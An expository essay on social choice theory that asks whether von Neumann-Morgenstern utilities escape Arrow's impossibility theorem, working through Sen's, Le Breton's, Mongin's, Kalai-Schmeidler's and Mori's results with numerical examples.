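# Does von Neumann-Morgenstern expected utility escape Arrow's impossibility theorem?

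## Arrow's theorem, expected utility and the question between them

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one group preference. Kenneth Arrow published it in *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951. According to the theorem, when a group has three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet a few conditions that each look mild. A few years earlier, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published a theory of choice under risk. In their theory, a person whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms chooses as if each outcome had a number and the best gamble were the one with the highest average, weighted by probability. Economists call these numbers von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities.

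Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only individual rankings, which record whether a person prefers one option to another. A vNM utility also records, in a sense that needs some care, how strongly the person prefers it. This raises the question of whether a group could avoid Arrow's result by using its members' utilities instead.

### What Arrow proved

Suppose three people rank three options, a, b and c. Person 1's order is a, b, c; person 2's is b, c, a; and person 3's is c, a, b. They vote on each pair. Persons 1 and 3 prefer a to b, so a beats b by two votes to one. Persons 1 and 2 prefer b to c, so b beats c by two to one, and persons 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so c beats a by the same margin. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the group picks, two of its three members prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

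Condorcet and his successors mostly studied how particular voting procedures behave. Arrow instead listed properties that a procedure ought to have and asked which procedures have them. In his framework, a profile lists the preferences of every person in the group, and an aggregation rule is a function that assigns a group preference to each profile. The conditions below are given in their now-standard form, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

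- All profiles allowed. The rule has an output for every list of rankings that the members could possibly have, ties included.
- A complete and transitive group ranking. Of any two options, the group prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness). If the group holds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, it holds x at least as good as z (transitivity).
- Weak Pareto. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
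- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people stand towards those two. If every member compares x with y in the same way in two profiles, the group compares x with y in the same way in both.
- No dictator. There is no member whose strict preferences the group shares in every profile and for every pair of options.

Arrow's theorem is that, for a finite group and at least three options, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions.

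Each of these familiar rules fails at least one condition. Pairwise majority voting meets all the others but fails to give a ranking, as the example of the three people shows. A rule that copies person 1's ranking whatever the others think fails only the last condition. The Borda count, which gives an option points for its place in each person's order, fails IIA. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, the options a, b and c tie at three points each. If person 1 then moves b from second place to last, c has four points to a's three. The group now strictly prefers c to a, although nobody has changed their mind about those two options.

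With only two options the trouble disappears. IIA then has nothing to exclude, and majority voting meets every condition.

Weakening the conditions gives mixed results. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are "single-peaked": the options lie along a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each person likes an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. The three people above do not have single-peaked preferences, because each option is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle of three options last. Another proposal requires transitivity only for the group's strict preferences, not for indifference. Allan Gibbard showed that this is not much of an improvement on dictatorship, because the rules it allows are all oligarchies, in which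 some set of members gets its way whenever they agree and any one of them can block a strict group preference for the option they like less.

IIA has drawn the most criticism, some of it about strength of preference. If a person ranks several options between x and y, the gap between x and y may be wide, but under IIA the rule cannot use this clue. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks the clue is useful and calls IIA an unfortunate idea. Amartya Sen, whom he quotes, was more cautious, because many options can fall within a small interval and none within a large one. Person 1 ranks b between a and c, but the ranking doesn't show whether b is nearly as good as a or barely better than c. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory provides a way to find out.

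### From gambles to numbers

Their theory concerns preferences among lotteries. An outcome is one of the basic things that can happen, with no chance involved, and a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery, with a probability of 1 on that outcome. The probabilities are part of the lottery's description, as in roulette, so everybody agrees on them.

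The first two of the four axioms require a person's preferences over lotteries to be complete and transitive, as Arrow required of the group's preferences. The third, continuity, says that if the person prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. This condition applies to one person's preferences and does not determine whether a group's preference shifts smoothly when its members' preferences do. The fourth, independence, says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the person's preference between them unchanged. Despite the similar name, this axiom differs from IIA, which constrains how a rule treats a whole group's preferences rather than how one person treats chances.

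If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, then, as Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem, there is a function U such that a lottery with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ on outcomes x₁, …, xₖ has the value

U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ),

and the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its value is higher. The right-hand side is the lottery's expected utility.

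The numbers come from comparing outcomes with gambles. Person 1, for example, prefers a to b and b to c. The best outcome, a, gets the number 1, and the worst, c, gets 0. By continuity, person 1 finds some mixture of a and c exactly as good as b. One could find this mixture by offering person 1 a choice between b for certain and a gamble on a or c, then adjusting the chance of a until person 1 is indifferent. If this happens at a 90 per cent chance of a and a 10 per cent chance of c, b gets the number 0.9.

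Person 1 can be indifferent between b and only one mixture of a and c, because a higher chance of a is always better. For example, a 95 per cent chance of a and a 90 per cent chance, with c otherwise, can be represented as two lotteries on the same hundred tickets. Ninety tickets give a under both lotteries, five give c under both, and the other five give a under one and c under the other. By independence, the ninety-five shared tickets make no difference to the preference, so person 1, who prefers a to c, must prefer the lottery with the better chance of a. The same argument applies to any two different chances of a.

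That one number is enough to predict every choice person 1 will make among lotteries on the three outcomes. Consider a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of a, 50 per cent of b and 20 per cent of c. Independence lets us replace b with the gamble on a and c that person 1 finds equally good. The result is a lottery on a and c alone, in which the chance of a is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. This is also the original lottery's expected utility, 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0. Any other lottery can be reduced to a chance of a in the same way, and person 1 prefers the lottery with the larger chance. So person 1 would choose b for certain over an 80 per cent chance of a with c otherwise.

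The construction needs continuity. Someone might think c so bad that they would prefer b to any gamble on a and c, however small the chance of c. For that person, no such gamble is exactly as good as b, so the construction can't assign b a number.

### What the numbers leave open

The numbers 1 and 0 for person 1 were an arbitrary choice. Suppose that a had received 25 and c had received 5. Since b is exactly as good as the 90-10 gamble, its number must then be 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 5 = 23. Each new number is twenty times the old one plus five, and the new set predicts the same choices as the old. Any other starting pair would also work, provided that the better outcome gets the larger number, and the pair determines all the other numbers. Mongin and Pivato state formally that one may replace U by aU + b, where a and b are now numbers rather than options and a is positive, and that no other replacement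 preserves the expected utility formula. Mathematicians describe such a function as unique up to a choice of zero and unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit can both be correct because temperature scales allow the same choice.

Every such change preserves the ratios between gaps but not their absolute sizes. On both scales above, the gap between b and c is nine-tenths of the gap between a and c, but the gap between a and c is 1 on the first scale and 20 on the second. Saying that b is worth 0.9 to person 1 therefore describes how b compares with a and c in that person's choices, not how much person 1 cares about the whole matter. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, therefore warns that vNM utility characterises decisions, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not design it to measure well-being or to be added across individuals.

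Persons 2 and 3 can go through the same procedure. Person 2 ranks b best and a worst, and finds c exactly as good as a 20 per cent chance of b with an 80 per cent chance of a. Person 3 ranks c best and b worst, and finds a exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of c with a 60 per cent chance of b. If everyone's best outcome gets 1 and everyone's worst gets 0, the three people have the following utilities.

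| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The rankings are the same as at the start, so the majority preferences still form a cycle. But the numbers assigned to the middle outcomes differ a good deal. For person 1, the middle outcome, b, is almost as good as the best, while for person 2 the middle outcome, c, is only a little better than the worst.

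### The case for an escape

Arrow's theorem applies only when several people's preferences must be combined into one, so it does not constrain a single person with vNM preferences. If person 1 alone had to decide, the utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 would be enough to rank every lottery on a, b and c. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume a complete and transitive preference, while Arrow asked whether a group can derive one from its members' preferences, so the two theorems do not contradict each other.

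This merging of rankings can also happen within one person. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that people with circular preferences may be preferring whichever option does better on more of their criteria, so that each criterion acts like a voter. Susan Hurley later objected, in the case of moral criteria, that a criterion's ranking of a given set of options is fixed, whereas a person's can change, so it is wrong to require a rule that works for every profile. Either way, the theorem becomes relevant through the merging. A person whose preferences over lotteries already satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms has either completed it or never needed it.

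The argument that vNM utility escapes the theorem for a group starts from how little information the rankings contain. The three people's rankings are symmetrical. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a produces the same three rankings, each now held by a different person, so a rule that favours no person and no option can only declare a three-way tie.

Adding the utilities in each row of the table breaks the symmetry. The totals are 1.4 for a, 1.9 for b and 1.2 for c, so the group ranks b first, a second and c third. Two of the three people prefer a to b, but b ranks higher because moving from a to b lowers person 1's utility by only 0.1 and person 3's by only 0.4, while raising person 2's by 1. If person 1 valued b at 0.1 instead of 0.9, everyone's ranking would stay the same, but the totals would become 1.4, 1.1 and 1.2, putting a first. A rule that uses utilities can therefore distinguish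 between two groups that a rule using only rankings must treat alike.

Adding utilities also appears to meet all of Arrow's conditions, once they apply to lists of utilities instead of lists of rankings. Addition works for any list of numbers, and because it ranks options by their totals, the ranking cannot be circular. If everybody gives x a higher number than y, x has the higher total. No single person can decide every comparison, because the others' numbers can always outweigh theirs. Comparing x with y requires only the numbers people have given to those two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a remark that Arrow's theorem is about trying to do too much with too little information. On this view, the three people were stuck because the rule had discarded most of the information about them.

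Arrow had reasons for discarding it. In a 1950 passage that Pearce quotes, he assumed that "utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics". A defender of an escape can reasonably answer that the number 0.9 comes from choices anyone can watch person 1 make between b for certain and gambles on a and c. If a ranking is acceptable evidence because it shows up in choices, then so is a vNM utility.

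His other reason is harder to answer. Arrow wrote in 1951 that even if strength of preference could be measured within each person, it "seems to make no sense to add" one individual's utility to another's. The best reply is that each number in the table is a probability, not an amount of feeling. It is the chance of getting one's best outcome, with one's worst as the alternative, that would make the gamble exactly as good as the outcome in question. In that respect, 0.9 means the same for person 1 as for person 3. Putting everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1 is a further proposal about how to treat people, and it might seem fair because nobody gets a longer scale than anybody else. But it doesn't follow from the vNM theorem, which leaves each person's unit open and so doesn't make the distance between one person's worst and best outcomes equal to another's.

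Pearce gives an example that makes a strong case for considering more than rankings. He must choose between x and y on behalf of five kindergarten children, of whom four prefer x and one prefers y. With no other information, he picks x. Then he learns that the four would get to choose 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that will kill her slowly under x but be cured under y. He immediately switches to y, although no child's ranking has changed. He grants that this information is more about the options than about the preferences, so he offers a second version. In this one, the first four children shrug and ask whether they can go back to playing, while the fifth says that x would cause her a crisis from which she would probably never recover. He again leans towards y. IIA plays no part in either version because there are only two options, so Pearce is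 objecting to the use of rankings as the sole input.

The example shows that strength of preference matters, but it gives less support to measuring that strength with vNM utilities. If x and y are the only outcomes, each child's preferred outcome gets 1 and the other gets 0, so x wins by four to one, just as it would in a vote. The utilities begin to reflect the fifth child's plight only when there is a third outcome to compare with x and y. If we add one in which she gets her cure but every child loses every toy, the first four might put y at 0.999 on a scale from losing every toy to having 1,001 to choose from, and y would win by nearly five to four.

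The decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed the idea theoretically. He replaced Arrow's rankings with a vNM utility function for each member, imposed axioms analogous to Arrow's, and obtained a utility function for the group. He stated explicitly that the result requires interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain in utility is larger or smaller than another's, and discussed who should make such judgements and how. *VNM expected utility theory* describes a more practical arrangement for a group that faces many decisions. Each member states a utility for each outcome, and the group maximises the total. Everyone's stated utilities must keep to a given mean and variance over time, so that nobody can win every decision by naming enormous numbers. The essay presents this as a way of sharing power within the group, not welfare.

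Both schemes add something to the vNM axioms to put the members on a common scale, either a judgement about people or a rule about what they may report. Economists questioned early on how much of the escape depends on that addition. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when everyone has vNM preferences. Ten years later, Kalai and Schmeidler proved a version of this conjecture for four or more options, as Brandl and Brandt (2017) recount in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*.

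## The case that there is no escape

Samuelson made his conjecture in "Arrow's Mathematical Politics", where he assumed that the group as well as its members had vNM preferences. One reason to agree with him is that nobody's utilities have a fixed unit, but the sum of several people's utilities depends heavily on the units.

In the example of three people ranking a, b and c, the totals depend heavily on the scale used for each person's numbers. Multiplying person 3's numbers by ten, so that a gets 4, b gets 0 and c gets 10, changes none of this person's choices between lotteries, but it moves c from last place to first in the totals and b from first to last. The table also gives the results of multiplying person 1's or person 2's numbers instead.

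| Numbers multiplied by ten | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Group's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | b, a, c |
| Person 1's | 10.4 | 10 | 1.2 | a, b, c |
| Person 2's | 1.4 | 10.9 | 3 | b, c, a |
| Person 3's | 5 | 1.9 | 10.2 | c, a, b |

Each time, the group ends up with the ranking of the person whose numbers went up. All four rows describe the same preferences, so we can't use the preferences to choose among the rows.

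Non-comparability rules this out by requiring the group preference to stay the same when each person's utilities are separately given a new zero and unit. If the rule's input is what people prefer, two sets of numbers that describe the same preferences are the same input and must lead to the same output. This reason doesn't depend on a moral objection to comparing people. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) points out that non-comparability still allows comparisons of utility gaps within one person. A rule may use the fact that, for person 1, the gap between a and b is smaller than the gap between b and c. The problem arises when IIA is added.

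### Sen's theorem

Amartya Sen published the basic result in 1970, as Theorem 8\*2 of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. His rules take a list of utilities, one number for each person and option, and return a group ranking. His version of IIA requires the group to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if every person gives x the same utility in both, and likewise y. This is more permissive than Arrow's version, since the ranking may depend on the size of the numbers as well as their order, and adding up utilities satisfies it. Sen proved that, with three or more options and no limits on the utilities people may have, a rule has a dictator if it always gives a complete and transitive ranking and meets weak Pareto, his version of IIA and non-comparability.

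The proof consists mostly of changing scales. Take two profiles in which everyone ranks x and y alike, though the gaps between the numbers may be very different. Consider one person, and write U for that person's utilities in the first profile and V for those in the second. If the person is not indifferent between x and y, let

α = (V(x) − V(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)) and β = V(x) − αU(x).

The person ranks x and y the same way both times, so U(x) − U(y) and V(x) − V(y) have the same sign. Therefore α, the second difference divided by the first, is positive, and αU + β represents the same preferences as U. With β = V(x) − αU(x), this function equals V(x) at x and V(y) at y. If the person is indifferent both times, α = 1 and β = V(x) − U(x) give the same result.

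We get a third profile by applying each person's own α and β to all of their numbers in the first profile, including those for other options.

1. By non-comparability, the group ranks x and y in the third profile as it did in the first, since only zeros and units have changed.
2. By IIA, the group ranks x and y in the third profile as it does in the second, since everyone's numbers for x and y are the same in both.
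3. The group therefore ranks x and y the same way in the first profile and the second.

We assumed only that each member ranks x and y the same way in both profiles. So the group's ranking of x and y depends only on the members' rankings of x and y, which is Arrow's version of IIA. The utility numbers make no difference beyond those rankings, so by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator.

Lowering person 1's number for b from 0.9 to 0.1 moved a ahead of b in the totals, which seemed a sensible response to a stronger preference. But multiplying the original numbers 1, 0.9 and 0 by nine and subtracting eight gives 1, 0.1 and −8, which represent the same preferences as the original numbers. For a and b, these are exactly the numbers of the person with the stronger preference. Only the number for c distinguishes the two cases, and under IIA it cannot affect the comparison between a and b. More generally,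 a vNM utility carries information about strength of preference only in the ratios between differences in utility. Such a ratio requires at least three outcomes, so a rule that satisfies IIA cannot use it to compare two.

Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them satisfies non-comparability, because the rescaling removes any change of zero or unit. But it breaks IIA. Suppose person 1 raises c from 0 to 8/9, leaving a at 1 and b at 0.9. Person 1's range shrinks to 1/9, so the gap of 0.1 between a and b now takes up nine-tenths of it. After rescaling, person 1's number for b is 0.1, and the group totals are 1.4 for a, 1.1 for b and 1.2 for c. The group preferred b to a before the change and now prefers a to b, although nobody's original numbers for a or b changed. A defender of rescaling has to say that person 1's opinion of c is relevant to the choice between a and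 b. That position is respectable, but it gives up one of Arrow's conditions rather than using better information to meet them all.

### How the power of a group shrinks to one person

Sen's argument relies on Arrow's theorem for its last step. The proof of that theorem uses coalitions, where a coalition is any set of group members. A coalition is decisive for x over y if the group strictly prefers x to y whenever everyone in the coalition does. By weak Pareto, the coalition of all members is decisive for every pair.

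A coalition that gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees is decisive over every pair. Suppose the group prefers x to y whenever all the coalition's members do and everyone outside it strictly prefers y to x. Take a third option, z. Let the members rank x first, y second and z third, and let the outsiders put y above both x and z, ordering x and z however they like. The group prefers x to y by supposition and y to z by weak Pareto, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. By IIA, this preference can depend only on how people rank x and z. The members all prefer x to z, and the outsiders could have ranked that pair in any way, so the coalition is decisive for x over z. A similar argument, with z at the top of the members' rankings, makes it decisive for z over y. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair.

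A decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller decisive coalition. Suppose persons 1 and 2 together are decisive, and the three people have their original rankings: a, b, c for person 1, b, c, a for person 2, and c, a, b for person 3. Persons 1 and 2 both prefer b to c, so the group does too. Now the group has to rank a and b.

- If it strictly prefers b to a, person 2 has prevailed against both of the others, and is therefore decisive for every pair.
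- If it holds a at least as good as b, it must prefer a to c, because it prefers b to c. Only person 1 prefers a to c, so person 1 is decisive for every pair.

Either way, one of them is a dictator. In a larger group, any decisive coalition can be split in two, with one part given person 1's ranking, the other person 2's, and everyone outside the coalition person 3's. One of the two parts must then be decisive. If the group is finite, starting with everyone and repeatedly splitting the decisive part leads to a single decisive person. The argument relies on Condorcet's cycle. A group that must have a transitive ranking has to break the cycle somewhere, and under IIA each way of breaking it makes some person or coalition decisive over every pair of alternatives.

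### When the options are lotteries

A good objection to applying Arrow's theorem to vNM preferences is that his proof needs people to be able to rank the options in any order, and the vNM axioms exclude many rankings of lotteries. The axioms let outcomes have any utilities, so people can rank outcomes in any order, but the purpose of vNM utilities is to rank lotteries. Someone who prefers a to b, for example, has to rank an even chance of a and b between the two. Restrictions of this sort sometimes remove the impossibility, as restricting people to single-peaked preferences does. They also remove it for lotteries on two outcomes, a and b. Each person then wants the chance of a to be as high as possible or as low as possible, or doesn't care, and majority voting gives a complete and transitive ranking of all the lotteries.

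Counting lotteries as options weakens the case for an escape in another way, though. A complete ranking of the lotteries already contains everything in a vNM utility function. The function is therefore a compact record of a ranking over a longer list of options, and Arrow's theorem is about combining rankings. The open question is whether the limits that the vNM axioms place on these rankings make an escape possible.

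Von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) preferences don't escape Arrow's theorem when there are three or more outcomes. As Brandl and Brandt recount, Michel Le Breton showed this in his 1986 thesis. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite had found a simple condition in 1979 on the set of preferences people may have that is enough for Arrow's impossibility to hold, and Le Breton showed that vNM preferences meet it.

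The method is called local because it works on a few options at a time. The lotteries on a, b and c can be drawn as the points of a triangle with the three outcomes at its corners. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) shows that a vNM utility function can assign any three numbers to three lotteries that don't lie on one line. People can therefore rank those three lotteries in any order, so Arrow's proof applies to them alone, and one person decides every comparison among them. Another such triple that shares two lotteries with the first must have the same dictator, because otherwise two people would each decide the shared pair, and they might disagree about it. Chains of overlapping triples connect all the lotteries in the triangle, so one person decides everything. Le Breton and Trannoy used the same result of Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite to prove that an Arrow-style rule can't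 combine people's opinions about inequality either.

Mongin's own proof doesn't use Arrow's theorem, and it makes the role of the units easier to see. He assumes IIA, non-comparability and strong Pareto, under which the group prefers x to y if some members strictly prefer x and nobody prefers y. He first derives from IIA and Pareto that the group's preference between two lotteries depends only on the numbers that the members give them. The rule therefore ranks lists of numbers, with one number per person.

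Given non-comparability, the ranking of any two lists then stays the same if the same list is added to both or if both are multiplied by the same positive number. So the lists at least as good as a list of zeros form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two lists in the set is also in it. The lists worse than a list of zeros form another convex set. Since the two sets don't overlap, a flat boundary separates them, which is a line for two people and a plane for three. The boundary consists of the lists for which some weighted sum of utilities is zero. The group therefore always prefers the lottery with the higher weighted sum, where no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

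At this point the rule looks utilitarian. But suppose that persons 1 and 2 both have positive weights. Then there are two lotteries, p and q, such that person 1 prefers p, everybody else prefers q, and the weighted total is higher for p. Multiplying person 2's utilities by a large enough number makes the total higher for q. This changes nobody's preferences, so by non-comparability it shouldn't change the group's preference either. To avoid the contradiction, one person must have all the weight, and that person is a dictator. The argument is the same as multiplying person 3's numbers by ten, except that it now applies to every rule that meets the conditions. Some rules still meet them, such as one in which person 1 decides and person 2 gets a say only when person 1 is indifferent.

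The theorem applies whenever the group's members have vNM preferences and the group considers only those preferences, whether or not the group itself has vNM preferences. Mongin says that this is the precise sense in which the vNM hypothesis does not get around Arrow's theorem. He suspected that social choice theorists had believed this since the 1970s, but he knew of no explicit statement of it. He also noted that the impossibility is easy to remove. It is enough to let the rule compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses, as several well-known rules do.

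Someone who wants to keep non-comparability could instead restrict people's preferences further. Brandl and Brandt showed that, given some mild requirements on the variety of preferences, a rule that treats all members alike can meet Arrow's conditions only if each person sorts the outcomes into two grades, acceptable and unacceptable, with no distinctions inside a grade. The only such rule corresponds to approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like. But nobody can then place b nine-tenths of the way from c to a, so the restriction rules out the differences in strength of preference that motivated the escape.

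### Letting the rule see more at once

Le Breton and Mongin apply IIA to every pair of lotteries, which is a strong requirement. For example, person 1 prefers b for certain to an even chance of a or c whether b is worth 0.9 or 0.51, so IIA forbids the rule from considering how strong that preference is when it ranks these two lotteries. A defender of the escape could object that the theorem again excludes the information that matters. Brandl and Brandt themselves think weaker versions of IIA are natural for lotteries.

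*Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (Kalai and Schmeidler 1977) weakens both IIA and the condition against dictators, but the impossibility remains when there are four or more outcomes. On Brandl and Brandt's account, its rules take each member's whole vNM preference as input and give a vNM preference for the group as output. Its version of IIA requires that if everyone's preferences over the lotteries on a set of outcomes are the same in two profiles, the group's preferences over those lotteries are the same too. In ranking lotteries on a, b and c, a rule may therefore use everyone's full utilities for a, b and c. The condition against dictators excludes only rules that copy one member's entire preference over lotteries in every profile.

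Adding utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 fails this weaker IIA as well. When person 1 moves c to 8/9, everyone keeps the same preferences over lotteries on a and b, yet the group's preference between a and b reverses. Qiaochu Yuan explained why in a comment on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post about having an AI act on humanity's combined preferences. Considering only some of the outcomes changes the scale on which each person's utilities run from worst to best.

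The theorem needs four outcomes because with three, a rule can satisfy the conditions without simply copying one person. Under one such rule, the group ranks the outcomes a, b and c exactly as person 1 does. If persons 1 and 2 have the same strict order, the group's utility for the middle outcome, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), is the average of theirs. In every other case the group copies person 1. Person 1 therefore decides every comparison between sure outcomes, as Sen's theorem requires, but person 2 can influence comparisons between gambles. IIA doesn't prevent this, since a gamble on all three outcomes leaves no other outcome for the group to ignore. The group's utilities can jump when someone's order changes, but one can smooth the rule by shrinking person 2's weight to zero as either person's utility for their middle outcome approaches 0 or 1.

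With a fourth outcome, IIA applies to every set of three, and the group's numbers for the different sets must be consistent. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 both rank the outcomes a, b, c, d from best to worst, and both give a the number 1 and d the number 0. Person 1 puts b at 0.8 and c at 0.4, while person 2 puts b at 0.4 and c at 0.1. If the group averages within each set of three, b gets 0.6 in the set a, b, d, and c gets 0.25 in the set a, c, d, so c is about 42 per cent of the way from d to b. But in the set b, c, d, person 1 places c halfway from d to b and person 2 places it a quarter of the way, so averaging there gives 37.5 per cent, which is inconsistent with the other two sets. This example rules out only averaging, but the theorem rules out every compromise that meets the conditions.

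Those conditions include continuity of the rule, which means that small changes in people's preferences produce only small changes in the group's. Kalai and Schmeidler state in their abstract that the conjecture is false without it. Brandl and Brandt, however, credit Hylland (1980), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, a comment on Kalai and Schmeidler's paper, with pointing out that continuity is not required. Both statements can be correct only if Hylland's version changes another condition. Chichilnisky, in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, also used continuity of the rule to obtain an impossibility, but without IIA.

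The four theorems differ as follows.

| Theorem | What counts as an option | What IIA covers | Must the group have vNM preferences? | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen | Sure outcomes | Each pair of outcomes | No | Three |
| Le Breton | All lotteries | Each pair of lotteries | No | Three |
| Mongin | All lotteries | Each pair of lotteries | No | Three |
| Kalai and Schmeidler | Sure outcomes, with lotteries implicit in the preferences | All lotteries on each set of outcomes | Yes | Four |

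Sen assumes little, applying Pareto and IIA only to sure outcomes, but his dictator might have no control over gambles. Kalai and Schmeidler use a weak form of IIA to derive a dictator who controls everything, but they have to assume that the group has vNM preferences. That assumption is the easiest to dispute, since it is far from obvious that a group should treat risk as a rational individual does. But rejecting it wouldn't help much against Le Breton's or Mongin's theorems, which don't use it. Escaping those requires giving up IIA for pairs of lotteries or bringing in comparisons between people.

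### An impossibility without IIA

Even without IIA, another reasonable-looking condition causes trouble for vNM preferences. Giving up IIA would let us add utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and it may seem like a minor loss, particularly to someone who never saw why person 1's opinion of c should be irrelevant. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori 2026) drops IIA and considers decisions in two stages. The rule first combines preferences within each district. It then replaces every resident's preference with the district's and combines the results. Representative consistency requires the outcome to be the same however the districts are drawn.

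Mori proves that with three or more outcomes, no rule for vNM preferences satisfies representative consistency and weak Pareto while also treating all people alike and all outcomes alike. He took up expected utility because plain rankings might have been too coarse for the task, but the impossibility arises with fewer outcomes under the finer vNM preferences. For rankings, it begins at four outcomes, and two rules still meet the conditions when there are three. One puts every outcome that somebody ranks first in the top tier, then every outcome that somebody ranks first among the rest in the next tier, and so on.

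Replacing weak Pareto with strong Pareto produces a conflict even if the rule is allowed to favour some people or outcomes. Suppose that person 1 cares only about getting x, person 2 cares only about getting y, and person 3 is indifferent between all outcomes. Let r be the preference that the rule assigns to the group consisting of persons 1 and 2. Strong Pareto implies that combining a preference with indifference leaves the preference unchanged.

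1. Put persons 1 and 2 in one district and person 3 in another. Two people now have the preference r and one is indifferent, so the group's preference is r.
2. Put persons 1 and 3 in a district instead. Person 3 takes on person 1's preference, and by representative consistency the group's preference must still be r.
3. Keep person 3's new preference and put persons 1 and 2 in a district again. Two people now have the preference r, the third cares only about x, and the result must once more be r.

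So person 3's preference for x has no effect. But r also ranks y above a third outcome, z, because strong Pareto makes the pair prefer both x and y to z. There are therefore two lotteries that are equally good under r, one offering some chance of x and the other some chance of y, with z otherwise. Person 3 strictly prefers the lottery with x and the other two are indifferent, so strong Pareto requires the group to prefer it too, which means the group's preference cannot be r.

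Representative consistency is a demanding condition, and a group that never votes by district has less reason to accept it than weak Pareto. Adding rescaled utilities violates it, as an example with three people shows. The first person ranks x first and y last, with everything else halfway between. The second is indifferent among all outcomes, and the third has the first person's preferences reversed. On scales from 0 to 1, the opposed preferences cancel and all outcomes tie. But if the first two people form a district, the district's preference is the same as the first person's. That preference then counts twice against the third person's, and x wins.

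If the second person is indifferent, averaging the two people's utilities should give the first person's preference at half strength. A vNM preference can't represent this, because halving all of a person's utilities only changes the unit. Mori notes that Blackorby and Donaldson used a similar condition in 1984 with utilities that were comparable between people, and that it helped to characterise several utilitarian rules instead of leading to an impossibility.

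## What the continuity axiom does and does not supply

"Continuity" has three easily confused meanings in this debate. The vNM continuity axiom can seem to make an escape possible because it turns person 1's order of a, b and c into the numbers 1, 0.9 and 0.

- Continuity of a person's preferences is the vNM axiom, under which person 1, for example, finds some gamble on a and c exactly as good as b.
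- Continuity of the group's preferences is the same condition, applied to the group's own preferences over lotteries.
- Continuity of the rule means that small changes in people's preferences produce only small changes in the group's.

A rule can give the group continuous preferences without being continuous itself. One example is adding members' utilities after scaling each member's from 0 to 1. The total is an expected utility, so the group always has vNM preferences, but a tiny change in one member's preferences can reverse the group's.

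### One person's outcomes on one scale

The continuity axiom puts all of one person's outcomes on a single scale but doesn't relate that scale to anyone else's. All three people still satisfy the axiom if we multiply any one person's numbers by ten, so we can't use it to choose among the resulting totals. Le Breton's and Mongin's theorems still yield a dictator even though they assume that every member satisfies the axiom.

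Some people find the axiom too demanding even for one person. *VNM expected utility theory* treats it as vNM theory's biggest weakness as a standard of rationality, and gives the example of someone who prefers green socks to red ones. If this person also hopes for immortality, the axiom implies that they would give up some small chance of it to get the green socks, yet refusing doesn't seem irrational.

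Without the continuity axiom, people can have lexicographic preferences, which rank lotteries much as a dictionary orders words. Melvin Hausner developed the theory for the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. Each outcome gets an ordered list of numbers instead of a single utility. To compare two lotteries, the person works out the expected value of the first number for each and chooses the lottery with the higher value. The second number matters only if the lotteries tie on the first, the third only if they also tie on the second, and so on.

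Suppose a person thinks c so bad that no chance of a could make up for any risk of c. We can represent these preferences with pairs of numbers, where the person compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. Let a have the pair (1, 1), b the pair (1, 0) and c the pair (0, 0). The person prefers a to b, because the first numbers are equal and a has the higher second number. A gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of a and a 0.1 per cent chance of c has the pair (0.999, 0.999). The person prefers b to this gamble, and to any other gamble on a and c with some chance of c, because b has the higher first number. These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but no gamble on a and c is exactly as good as b.

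The first number in each list behaves almost exactly like a vNM utility, and its zero and unit are just as arbitrary. The second is less definite still, because we can also add any multiple of the first number to it without changing the preferences described. For example, the pairs (1, 6), (1, 5) and (0, 0) describe the same preferences as the pairs above. Dropping the continuity axiom therefore leaves more about the numbers open, and everything that was open about comparisons between people with the axiom remains open without it.

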